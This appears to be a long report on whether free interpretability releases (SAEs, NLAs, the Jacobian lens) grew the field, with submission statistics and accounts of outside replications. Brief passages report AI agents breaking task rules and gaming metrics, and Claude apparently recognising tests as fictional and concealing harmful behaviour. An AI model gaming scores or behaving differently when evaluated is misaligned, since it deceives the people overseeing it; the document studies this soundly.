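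*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a skill that is much harder to score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers rated them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' ratings differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

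The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The researchers' judgement was also unreliable. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model seemed to use few tokens and no web search. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time.

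*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models can come up with good research ideas themselves. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, using only the literature up to 2025, and the researchers compared these with human papers from 2026. The models covered the same tasks and methods as the human papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that these were mostly not good ideas that people had missed. The comparison somewhat favors the human papers, because people usually publish ideas that have already worked, while nobody had tried most of the models' proposals.

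### Which skills stay scarce?

Programming is becoming less of a barrier to entry. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Knowledge of other fields may not give people an advantage for long either. Lin and colleagues suggested that humans have an edge for now in borrowing methods from other sciences, because agents seem unlikely to think of doing so. But in Chanin's experiment, Claude's best idea came from an older field that Chanin didn't know well.

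Designing a good test still seems to require people. In the study by Chen and colleagues, humans chose the failures and set the rules, and the agents sometimes broke those rules. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In interpretability, researchers often have no good test of what an SAE or NLA finds in a real model.

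In May 2026, Neuronpedia asked for help with projects including a hard-to-game benchmark for NLAs and an explanation of why NLAs can sometimes label SAE features even though nobody trained them to. Johnny Lin and David Chanin, who wrote the requests, said contributors didn't necessarily need much experience. But they asked people to use AI as "a copilot, not the director", and not to paste the task into Claude or Codex and send back the result. Lin and Chanin use AI for coding too, but an unchecked chatbot answer is of little use to them, because they could produce one themselves and would still have to find its mistakes.

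Even experts can miss those mistakes. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a team at the non-profit Arcadia Impact describes a researcher who knew a task well but missed that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that work by AI agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Newcomers are more likely to miss such mistakes because they have seen fewer experiments go wrong.

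This is a reason to keep teaching people to build things by hand, even if they will later leave most of the coding to agents. Someone who has debugged a transformer has a better idea of where to look for errors. But working with agents is also a skill, and it was among the topics ARENA 8.0 participants requested most often. To help find the right balance, ARENA could have one group of learners do the exercises with an AI assistant and another without, then ask both to find errors deliberately placed in an agent's report.

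Judgement about what to study is harder to teach in a course because feedback takes so long. MATS prioritizes it when scoring applicants for empirical research, with research skills counting for 50% and machine learning and software engineering together for 28%. It then provides about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. If newcomers need that much attention from experienced researchers to develop good judgement, the supply of mentors will limit how many become researchers, no matter how many free tutorials and tools exist.

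## Has the field grown because of the releases?

Far more people are writing interpretability papers than two years ago. The best figures come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has met at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. Most of the free dictionaries and tools came out in the same period, but much else changed that could also explain the rise.

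### From 143 submissions to 801

The program chairs published the counts in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026). The gaps between workshops differ, so the growth has to be put on a yearly basis. The submission deadlines are in the calls for papers from ICML (2024), the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). For the last interval, the calculation is

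$$\left(\frac{801}{320}\right)^{365/259} \approx 3.6$$

| Workshop | Submission deadline | Submissions | Growth since the previous one | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 143 | | |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 320 | 2.2 times in 450 days | 1.9 times |
| ICML 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 801 | 2.5 times in 259 days | 3.6 times |

Submissions grew by a factor of 2.4 a year over the whole period. This is the most reliable of the three rates because it is based on two workshops held at the same conference and at the same time of year.

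Arditi and colleagues compare the workshop with the major AI conferences and find that all of them are growing roughly exponentially. At its average growth rate so far, the workshop would double twice more in about a year and a half, reaching about 3,200 submissions, as many as the ICLR conference had in 2022.

A workshop that welcomes unfinished work is easier to get into than a conference, so a fairer comparison uses papers that passed the same kind of review. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the papers accepted by five leading conferences and labelled their topics.

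| Year | All accepted papers | Mechanistic interpretability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,121 | 13 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 27 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 100 | 0.51% |

Each year, the number of interpretability papers grew by about 180%, while the number of accepted papers overall grew by 28%. If interpretability had grown only as fast as accepted papers overall, there would have been about 21 interpretability papers in 2025 instead of 100.

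Some of this growth may be relabelling. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues describe how scattered research communities came together under the term "mechanistic interpretability", so a paper that used the label in 2025 might have used another one in 2022. Counts by search term are also unreliable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the term found only 24 papers in Web of Science, an index of academic research, while other searches mostly turned up medical papers about biological mechanisms. However, relabelling can't explain all of the growth. If researchers had only switched labels, the broader topic "interpretability" should have stagnated, but Khanbayov and Kurban found that it grew 4.4-fold from 2022 to its peak, while the conferences grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025.

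### More people, or more papers written by AI?

AI tools can raise the number of papers without bringing anyone new into a field. The share of workshop submissions with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Arditi and colleagues ran every submission through Pangram, which detects AI-written text, and both single-author papers and those from repeat first authors scored higher than average.

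Even so, most of the growth came from additional people. Based on the percentages, there were about 140 different first authors in 2024 and about 700 in 2026, a fivefold increase that is only slightly less than the 5.6-fold increase in papers. Excluding single-author papers, submissions still grew 2.2-fold a year.

It is less clear how many of the 700 did research worth reading. The chairs are specialists, but they often read an abstract three times and still didn't know what it claimed. They rejected 59 submissions before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the bibliography contained egregious fabrications. But the workshop had room for only about 200 posters, and the chairs accepted further papers as virtual posters because they met the quality bar. So more papers met the bar in 2026 than the workshop received in 2024.

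That conclusion assumes that review standards stayed the same, but AI has affected reviewing too. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified almost every 2024 review as human-written. In 2026, it flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% of reviews in full. Heavily AI-written papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. For 24 such papers that received both kinds of review, the gap was 1.38 points.

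Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text in over 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers, and papers that read as heavily AI-written had a much lower acceptance rate. But Pangram measures style and doesn't show who had the idea or ran the experiment. A researcher who did sound work and used AI to polish the writing in a second language could get a high score.

The analysis doesn't break submissions down by topic, model studied or authors' employers, the three breakdowns that would help most here. The interpretability teams at a few laboratories seem too small to supply 700 first authors, so most of them are probably outsiders. The survey by Barez and colleagues is consistent with this. Most of its 27 authors work at universities or small organisations, and only one lists a frontier lab (Anthropic, alongside MIT). But survey authors may not be typical of people who run experiments.

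### Five other explanations

The field would have grown somewhat anyway because AI research as a whole was expanding, but that expansion, at 28% a year, accounts for only a small part of the field's growth. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest investment, a larger research community and easier publishing as likely reasons for the wider expansion, but they did not test these explanations.

AI tools are a more likely explanation for the growth. A commenter on the workshop analysis reported that single-author papers at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a general machine learning journal, had increased 13-fold in one year. The journal now limits most solo authors to two submissions a year. Single-author papers at the workshop increased about 15-fold in two years, so the growth in solo interpretability work is not unusual.

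AI tools could also explain why interpretability grew faster than other subjects. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on computers and an agent can test its findings by intervening in the model. An agent can finish such a study overnight, but would need a person's help to study robots or patients.

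Funding and training have also grown. For example, applications to ARENA's London course doubled in eight months. But fellowships are probably too small to directly account for much of the increase. A MATS cohort has about 120 people spread over many areas of AI safety, while workshop submissions rose by 481 between the last two editions.

Better open-weight models gave outsiders something worth studying. Researchers can train probes on Llama or Qwen, or steer these models, without a released dictionary. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research on how language models handle syntax. Even in the 140 mechanistic papers it covers, the most frequent methods were probing and tests of the model's behaviour. Free dictionaries can't have done much to increase that kind of work.

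Finally, laboratories attracted people with results as well as tools. Anthropic never released its dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, but its published findings could still have persuaded students to enter the field. More generally, Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the pressure to understand large models also grows as people use them more for serious purposes. In their list of ten fast-growing topics, mechanistic interpretability comes ninth, with growth of 3.7 times between 2024 and 2025. Work on reasoning grew 4.6 times and work on video generation 4.2 times, so a subject can evidently grow this quickly without the release of sparse autoencoders.

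The dates don't show whether the releases caused the growth. Google released the first Gemma Scope two months after the 2024 workshop's deadline. Growth was slower over the next 15 months than in the following interval, which included Gemma Scope 2 and in which it nearly doubled. By then, according to Arditi and colleagues, coding agents could also do much of the technical work on a research project. Three workshops provide only two intervals to compare, and researchers may need a year to turn a new dictionary into a paper.

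These causes also work together. An agent can test a hypothesis about SAE features overnight because someone has already trained the SAE, and the SAE is only useful because the model's weights are public. If the agent, the SAE or the public weights were missing, the resulting paper might not exist, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the growth each one caused.

### Which papers depend on free dictionaries?

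It is easier to show that researchers rely on the releases than that the releases made the field grow. Of the 138 SAE studies surveyed by Lamsiyah and colleagues, at least 64, or nearly half, use or compare existing dictionaries and do not make building a new one their main contribution.

*CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for how interpretable SAEs are, is the most explicit about why it uses released SAEs. It tests 93 of them and gives two reasons for not training new ones: avoiding the cost made it feasible to concentrate on the benchmark, and using public SAEs allowed a fair comparison with an earlier benchmark. A small team could have trained a few SAEs itself, but a benchmark needs a large and varied collection.

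*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) depends even more heavily on the releases. It tests whether automatic explanations still hold when a text's language, script or wording changes, at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 3. Its stated aim was to audit the public models, SAEs and labels that people use, so it could not have been done without the releases.

Researchers also seem to choose which models to study based on which have released dictionaries. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers six models, all of which have SAEs on Neuronpedia. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and two sizes of Gemma 2, all with public SAEs. Both papers appeared in mid-2026, when Gemma 2 was two years old and GPT-2 was seven. Gemma 2's continued use suggests that Lieberum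 and colleagues had some success promoting it to outside researchers.

Even a method meant to replace SAEs can be applied to the same model. In *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, Liu and Han (2026) offer components they found with independent component analysis, an older statistical technique, using only a million tokens. Perhaps they chose Gemma 2 2B because they could compare their components with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, or perhaps because the model is small and familiar.

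Some questions still require training new SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity on three models, and its researchers trained all 90 SAEs themselves. They needed SAEs that differed only in design and sparsity, whereas SAEs from different groups would also have differed in training text and size.

None of this shows that the releases enlarged the field. Someone who wrote a paper with Gemma Scope might otherwise have trained a small SAE, used a probe or studied another model. In that case the release changed the paper without adding a researcher. *CE-Bench* comes closest to showing that a release added one, because it names cost as the obstacle.

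Citations and downloads don't separate the two cases either. A paper may cite Gemma Scope only as background or for a training technique. Download counts miss everyone who uses a dictionary through Neuronpedia and count a person who downloads the same files ten times as ten people. Some makers have no download count at all. Hugging Face does not track downloads of Liu and Han's components, according to its page for them.

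### A test that could single out the releases

A better test would compare similar models with and without dictionaries, before and after a release. Gemma 3 got a full suite of dictionaries in December 2025, and Alibaba did not release one for Qwen3 until the spring of 2026. If dictionaries attract research, the number of new papers on Gemma 3 should have risen relative to Qwen3 between the two releases, and the gap should have narrowed after the second. The comparison would have to allow for the time it takes to write a paper and for the few single-layer SAEs that outsiders had already trained for Qwen3.

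Probing papers would be a useful check, because probes don't need a dictionary. If those papers shifted towards Gemma 3 by the same amount, the cause would probably be something else about the model, such as its quality or licence.

A paper's choice of layer is more precise evidence of a release's influence. Goodfire's only SAE for Llama 3.3 70B is for layer 50. Few researchers would have another reason to prefer layer 50 to layer 48, so a cluster of papers on layer 50 would suggest that the release influenced them. Dictionary settings can provide similar evidence. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* mainly uses dictionaries with 16,384 features, of which 10 to 20 are active at a time. The example code on the model card by McDougall and colleagues loads a dictionary of that size and sparsity, although the card recommends larger dictionaries with more active features for most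 purposes. The match could be a coincidence, and the study's results were similar with other settings.

These tests would show whether releases move researchers from one model to another. To find out whether releases also bring in new researchers, somebody would have to ask first-time authors what they would have done without the releases. The workshop's organizers could ask this on the submission form, along with the authors' affiliations, the model they studied and any released artifacts they used.

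### How much of the new work is about alignment?

Lamsiyah and colleagues assigned each of their 138 studies a main topic, and the table groups some of their categories together.

| Main topic | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to October) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing dictionaries and studying their features | 10 | 25 | 26 | 61 |
| Linguistics, retrieval and text analysis | 2 | 15 | 11 | 28 |
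| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |

Safety and alignment papers make up 12% of the total. Their share was 11% in both 2023–2024 and 2025, and 14% in 2026, which is no real change given how few papers there are. If the survey is representative, the number of safety papers has grown with the field, but the field has not shifted towards safety. By 2026, studies of speech and multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) outnumbered safety and alignment papers.

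Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that their counts don't show how common each topic is in the field as a whole. They searched academic indexes, so they probably missed much of the alignment research that appears only on blogs and forums. A paper about better dictionaries can also help someone else detect deception later. But the counts could also overstate alignment research, because the wider category for regulating a model's behaviour includes bias, refusals and making a model forget facts. Success at one of these may be weak evidence about whether a more capable system would pursue the wrong goals.

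Much of the remaining work is science for its own sake. The 140 syntax papers are about what language models know about grammar. Researchers at *CogInterp*, a separate NeurIPS workshop, use theories and experiments from cognitive science to describe how models reason and see. The main workshop has always had both safety and scientific purposes. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 edition, that over 600 people attended the previous one. They argue that not understanding neural networks causes problems for both safety and science.

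Many researchers say they study models' internals for safety reasons. Barez and colleagues accept this but doubt whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that tests of a model's behaviour miss. A paper's introduction can mention deceptive AI while its experiments concern capital cities, so a count of alignment research should be based on what researchers tested.

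## What have people outside the labs contributed?

Some people outside the labs have repeated a lab's results, some have extended them or built tools, and a few have found mistakes. Judging whether they have found anything useful requires looking at what particular people did with particular releases, because counts of papers can't show it.

### A game with 10,000 explanations

In 2023, Neuronpedia made the first attempt to involve large numbers of people, through a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 Small and explained what the neuron responded to, and a language model scored their explanations. Lin reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

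Players could therefore compete with the best language model of the time, at least by this measure. But the score only measures how well a language model can predict the neuron's activity from the explanation. Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers. If all the test passages are about rivers, the explanation "the word 'bank'" predicts the activity as well as the full explanation, so an incomplete explanation can get a top score.

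Lin hoped to use the explanations to fine-tune models that would explain neurons accurately. Neuronpedia dropped the game in early 2024 because it served only "one facet of a specific research question", and researchers with other interests also needed a platform. Scale would have become a problem anyway, since 10,000 explanations could cover at most 27% of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons, and a year later the site held 50 million labels.

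### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, on 6 July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. People outside the company soon began to test, extend and improve it.

The J-lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues define one matrix for each layer ℓ:

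$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

Here **h**<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ for token *t*. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how a small change in each number of that activation affects each number in the final layer at token *t*′, which is either *t* or a later token. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over tokens and prompts. In the second line, which applies the model's usual last steps, norm rescales the result, *W*<sub>U</sub> turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into percentages.

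In a toy model, let each activation have two numbers and the vocabulary have two words. The final layer's first number is the score for "spider" and its second is the score for "web". Two prompts give two different Jacobians, and the lens uses their average:

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

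The right-hand column of each matrix gives the effect of raising the activation's second number. Raising it makes "spider" more likely on both prompts, so that effect remains after averaging, but it makes "web" more likely on one prompt and less likely on the other, so those effects cancel out. For the activation (1, 2), the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 4 and "web" a score of 1, or about 95% to 5% without the rescaling. The logit lens, which leaves out the matrix *J*, would choose "web".

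Neuronpedia demonstrates this on a real model, Qwen, with a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. The top entry in the lens is "spiders", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that such unspoken words form a "workspace", a small set of representations that many parts of the model can read and use. They also tried the lens on safety problems in Claude. It showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during some tests of the model's behaviour, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internals to check this, so they could only test whether the lens works in models they can download.

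### Replications on open models

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the paper. Anthropic also asked an interpretability researcher for a public review. The researcher received an early draft and had time to try the method before publication.

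*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the reviewer and two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. A coding agent did most of this well when they gave it the paper, though the reviewer recommends carefully checking a lens built by an agent before relying on it.

The review is most valuable where it considers other explanations. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model may identify France and then look up its capital. Or it may combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without identifying the country. One can test this by swapping the representation of France for another country's in the middle layers, and separately swapping the representation of Paris for another capital's. If the model only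 uses Frenchness, the two swaps should work about equally well. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping the country worked much better, which supports two-step reasoning, but on some of the Qwen prompts the two swaps worked about equally well. The reviewer still thinks the two-step explanation is more likely, but the evidence from Qwen is less clear than that from Claude.

The three researchers also made the new observation that, on ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". For instance, they appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", shortly before the words "song" and "poem". When the researchers steered against these tokens, Qwen became worse at identifying the type of text. They call the result preliminary because steering can also damage a model more generally. English-language models may have similar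 representations that the lens misses because no single token names them.

The reviewer expects the J-lens to be about as useful as SAEs, mainly for suggesting hypotheses during an investigation. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter described a stricter test, planned in advance, that measured how well the lens detects when a model has silently followed a hint. A released lens for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.746, and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The lead was smaller than the commenter had required for success, so it is unclear whether the lens adds much beyond reading the transcript. However, it did not falsely detect hidden behaviour in control inputs.

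After publication, other people fitted lenses to more models. Elie Bakouch compared 38 open models within about a day. In the first week, Neuronpedia added ten models to its J-lens page, offered ready-made lenses for 36 models in total, and asked users to contribute more. *jspace-lenses* provides lenses for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of its 1,000 prompts, it estimates the matrix from 32 random combinations of the final layer's numbers. The full calculation for the Qwen model would need a backward pass for each of 3,584 numbers. The estimate is noisier for a single prompt, but much of the noise averages out over many.

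Fitting a lens to a model shows that the software runs on it. A replication also requires checking whether the words the lens shows are right and whether changing them changes the model's answer.

One of the few negative results is *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, in which the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 Small and Medium. In one set of results, the right answer ranked 11,184th in the first layer tested and 405th in the ninth, out of about 50,000 tokens. The first run fitted the lens on only 30 text sequences, but refitting it on 150 hardly changed the outcome.

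The model's size may be part of the explanation. In *The Jacobian lens*, the J-lens beat the logit lens on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, but neither recovered much on the two hardest sets of questions. On rhyming couplets, for example, the scores were 0.039 and 0.031. The GPT-2 experiment may also contain a coding error, since a rank in the thousands is very poor. Running a separately written version of the lens on the same texts would help distinguish between these explanations.

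### Bakouch's six experiments

Bakouch then ran longer experiments, handing most of the work to Anthropic's Claude Fable. In *J-space, open models*, Bakouch admits to not being an interpretability expert and calls everything except the personal introduction "vibe coded". Claude helped choose the questions, ran the experiments on a computing cluster almost unsupervised, and wrote the article, which Bakouch then revised with its help. Without Claude, Bakouch would not have had time to do the experiments, or even thought of doing them.

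The first experiment tests a natural prediction of the workspace theory. If the middle layers keep ideas available across tokens, a small change there should affect the output for longer than a change elsewhere. The standard J-lens can't show this because it averages over all later tokens. The agent therefore fitted a separate matrix for each distance Δ between the token it changed and the token where it measured the effect, using six models and 250 prompts per model.

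At first the prediction seemed partly right. In a middle layer of Qwen, the effect after 96 tokens was still 56% of the effect after 12. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, so the agent could measure effects at that distance only from roughly the first 30 tokens of each text, and early tokens may be unusual. On texts of 4,096 tokens, the figure was 26%, and the effect kept fading with distance instead of levelling off.

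In the longer texts, changes to early layers faded most slowly, followed by changes to middle layers and then late layers. This contradicts the simple version of the prediction, that changes to middle layers would fade most slowly. It doesn't refute the workspace theory, because a model could maintain an idea by rewriting it at each new token, and a test that follows a single change would miss this.

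Another measurement compares the whole set of word directions at one layer with the set at another layer or in another model. Let each row of *V* be the direction for one of 4,096 common tokens, after subtracting the average direction. The table *K* = *VV*<sup>T</sup> records how strongly each direction points along every other. The similarity of two sets, called CKA, is then

$$\text{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\langle K_A,K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}$$

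The formula multiplies matching entries of the two tables, adds up the results, and divides by the overall sizes of the tables. A value of 1 means the words have the same relationships in both sets, even if the two models use different coordinates. Two separate lenses for the same model score about 0.997, while different models score roughly 0.5 to 0.7 at similar depths. Within Qwen3 1.7B, the layers fall into an early block, a long middle block and a small late block, roughly as Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude.

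This block structure is encouraging because nobody specified where the boundaries should go. Bakouch also published the data and had the agent recalculate every number from the saved results. Recalculation catches copying errors but not a badly designed experiment. Only the repeat with longer texts revealed the problem with the 56% figure, and the other experiments may have similar problems that somebody with more experience would notice.

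### From the R-lens to the J++ lens

The R-lens is the outside contribution that has most clearly influenced a laboratory. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. They took the appearance of meaningful words in later layers as one sign of a workspace. According to Barez and colleagues, the J-lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the early layers may also have held readable words that the J-lens missed.

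*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests changes to how the software works backwards through the model. One change concerns SiLU, a function inside many MLPs that multiplies a number *z* by a factor σ(*z*) between 0 and 1. For *z* = −2, the factor is about 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The ordinary slope there is −0.09, because raising *z* slightly also changes the factor. The R-lens treats the factor as a constant, so it uses a slope of 0.12, and 0.12 × (−2) equals the actual output. The J-lens combines ordinary slopes across many layers, so errors can build up.

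A second change applies where the model multiplies two numbers, such as 3 × 4 = 12. The slopes are 4 for the first number and 3 for the second. Multiplying each number by its slope gives 12 + 12 = 24, twice the real output, so the R-lens halves both slopes. A third change treats the factor by which the model rescales an activation as a constant. All three changes leave the model's output unchanged and add almost no computation.

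The researchers compared the lenses on five kinds of text, including two-step questions, misspelled words and the first lines of rhyming couplets. They checked whether each lens's top ten words included the one the model should have been representing internally. The R-lens was no better on the smallest models, but it was better on all the others, and its lead was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14.

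This example could reflect a simple association between sushi and Japan instead of an early step in answering the question. A stronger test is to remove the "Japan" direction and see whether the model still answers correctly. The researchers ran this kind of test on 30 two-step questions, sampling eight answers to each before and after the removal. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller models, and only when the researchers limited the removal to the first half of the layers.

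At least some of the noise in early layers therefore came from the J-lens itself. The R-lens also showed two or three separate blocks of layers in Qwen 3.6 27B instead of four or five. This weakens one piece of the structural evidence for a workspace, although a word can be readable at an early layer without being available to many parts of the model.

The R-lens researchers released their lenses and matching J-lenses for comparison. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, they fitted each lens on 25 prompts, skipped the first four tokens and measured effects on the second-to-last layer. The reviewer and the two MATS scholars had used the same settings, so some of them may also be R-lens researchers.

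In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented a further improvement, the J++ lens. Kola Ayonrinde led the work as an Anthropic fellow, and Jack Lindsey is a senior author of the original J-lens paper. They adopted the R-lens method and added a way to deal with unusual tokens. The J-lens gives every token equal weight, even though some produce very noisy slopes. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a matrix *J*<sub>c</sub> for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights *w*<sub>c</sub>:

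$$J^{++}_\ell=\sum_c w_c\,J_c$$

Suppose one cluster contains 90% of the tokens and has a slope of 2, while a second contains the other 10% and has a slope of −20. The plain average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign for most tokens. Weighting the first cluster by one and the second by zero restores the slope of 2. In practice, Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the learned weights mostly discarded bad clusters.

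The J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. But Ayonrinde and Lindsey ran those tests themselves, and the Anthropic team asks readers to treat its *Circuits Updates* like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their lenses, as the R-lens researchers did, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

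By November there were so many lens variants that mischief (2026) drew a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*. The post also recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for methods that try to read a model's workspace, and a table from MATS that helps researchers choose a lens. A shared benchmark matters because the makers of each new lens have so far mostly chosen their own tests.

### Smaller projects with released lenses

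Other people have used ready-made lenses to study other questions. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) used Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen3 1.7B to turn a few words into a steering direction. The baseline was an existing direction for writing in capital letters, which came from a model fine-tuned to answer that way and took more resources to derive. Makwana's method ran on a MacBook and worked well for simple behaviours like writing in capitals, but it was unreliable for behaviours that a few words can't describe. It also sometimes made the model hallucinate.

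*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 saved versions of one model, from early pretraining to the end of training. Most models can't be studied this way because their makers release only the finished version. The project tracks only 32 random directions through training and provides full matrices only for the final model, so it can show when the structure changes but not much about particular concepts. Viswanath combined two of Anthropic's methods, using a released NLA for Llama 70B to describe the parts of an activation that can't be translated into words with the J-lens.

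### Emotions, network motifs and a small NLA

Other releases have also led to quick, small projects. Zach Goldfine's software for replicating papers, which Lin and colleagues featured in April 2026, came with a draft replication of an Anthropic paper about how models represent emotions. The draft covered six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between one and nine billion parameters. Users can submit their agents' replications of other papers for review. Lin and colleagues want to compare these with replications that people do by hand, a sensible precaution, since Claude at first missed a bug in Chanin's experiment.

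Michael Kenney, whose background and day job are in the physical sciences and machine learning, used a method from systems biology to search attribution graphs for motifs, which are small patterns of connections that appear more often than expected. In one classic motif, A influences C both directly and through B. The Dallas graph contains this pattern, since "Dallas" promotes "Austin" both directly and through "Texas".

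Kenney's tool could show whether models often combine a shortcut with a longer route, but the result depends on the random graphs used for comparison. Influence in an attribution graph only runs forwards, and the software has already removed the weakest nodes, so some motifs will be common even if the model does nothing interesting. The random graphs need to have the same restrictions.

Andy Xu trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest model in Anthropic's release had 7 billion. Neuronpedia's team tried Xu's NLA and found it surprisingly good for simple concepts, but they could not get it to show the model planning a rhyme and invited others to try.

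Two other outsiders, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, study a small model that OpenAI trained to write Python code, in which most of the weights are zero. They set the remaining weights to zero one at a time and measure how much the model's predictions change on many pieces of code. They aim to write a short program that correctly predicts when each weight matters. This is a much stricter standard than a plausible label, because the program's predictions can be tested and found wrong. Their website, Weightpedia, shows the first case studies.

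Some contributions mainly save other people time. Davide Zani's InterpKit lets users steer a model with a one-line command, and Melissa Wessel made a page that shows two Neuronpedia features side by side. Several other volunteers have improved SAELens. Contributions like these rarely lead to a paper of their own.

### Who checked the results, and who used them?

The table shows how independent the contributors to some of these projects were and whether anyone else tested their results.

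| Project | Who did it | Type of contribution | Check by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation game | Members of the public | Labels for neurons | A language model scored them |
| Replication on Qwen 3.6 27B | Reviewer invited by Anthropic, two MATS scholars | Replication and extension | Partial, through other groups' lenses |
| *J-space, open models* | Bakouch and an AI agent | Extension | Public data, but no known repeat by others |
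| GPT-2 test | An outside tester | Attempted correction | No known repeat |
| R-lens | Possibly a group linked to MATS | Correction and extension | Anthropic fellow compared it with two other lenses |
| J++ lens | Anthropic fellow and an Anthropic researcher | Extension | Public lenses, but no known repeat |
| Emotion replication | Goldfine, while learning from ARENA | Replication | Draft open to review |
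| Network motifs | Kenney, a scientist from another field | Tool | Public code |
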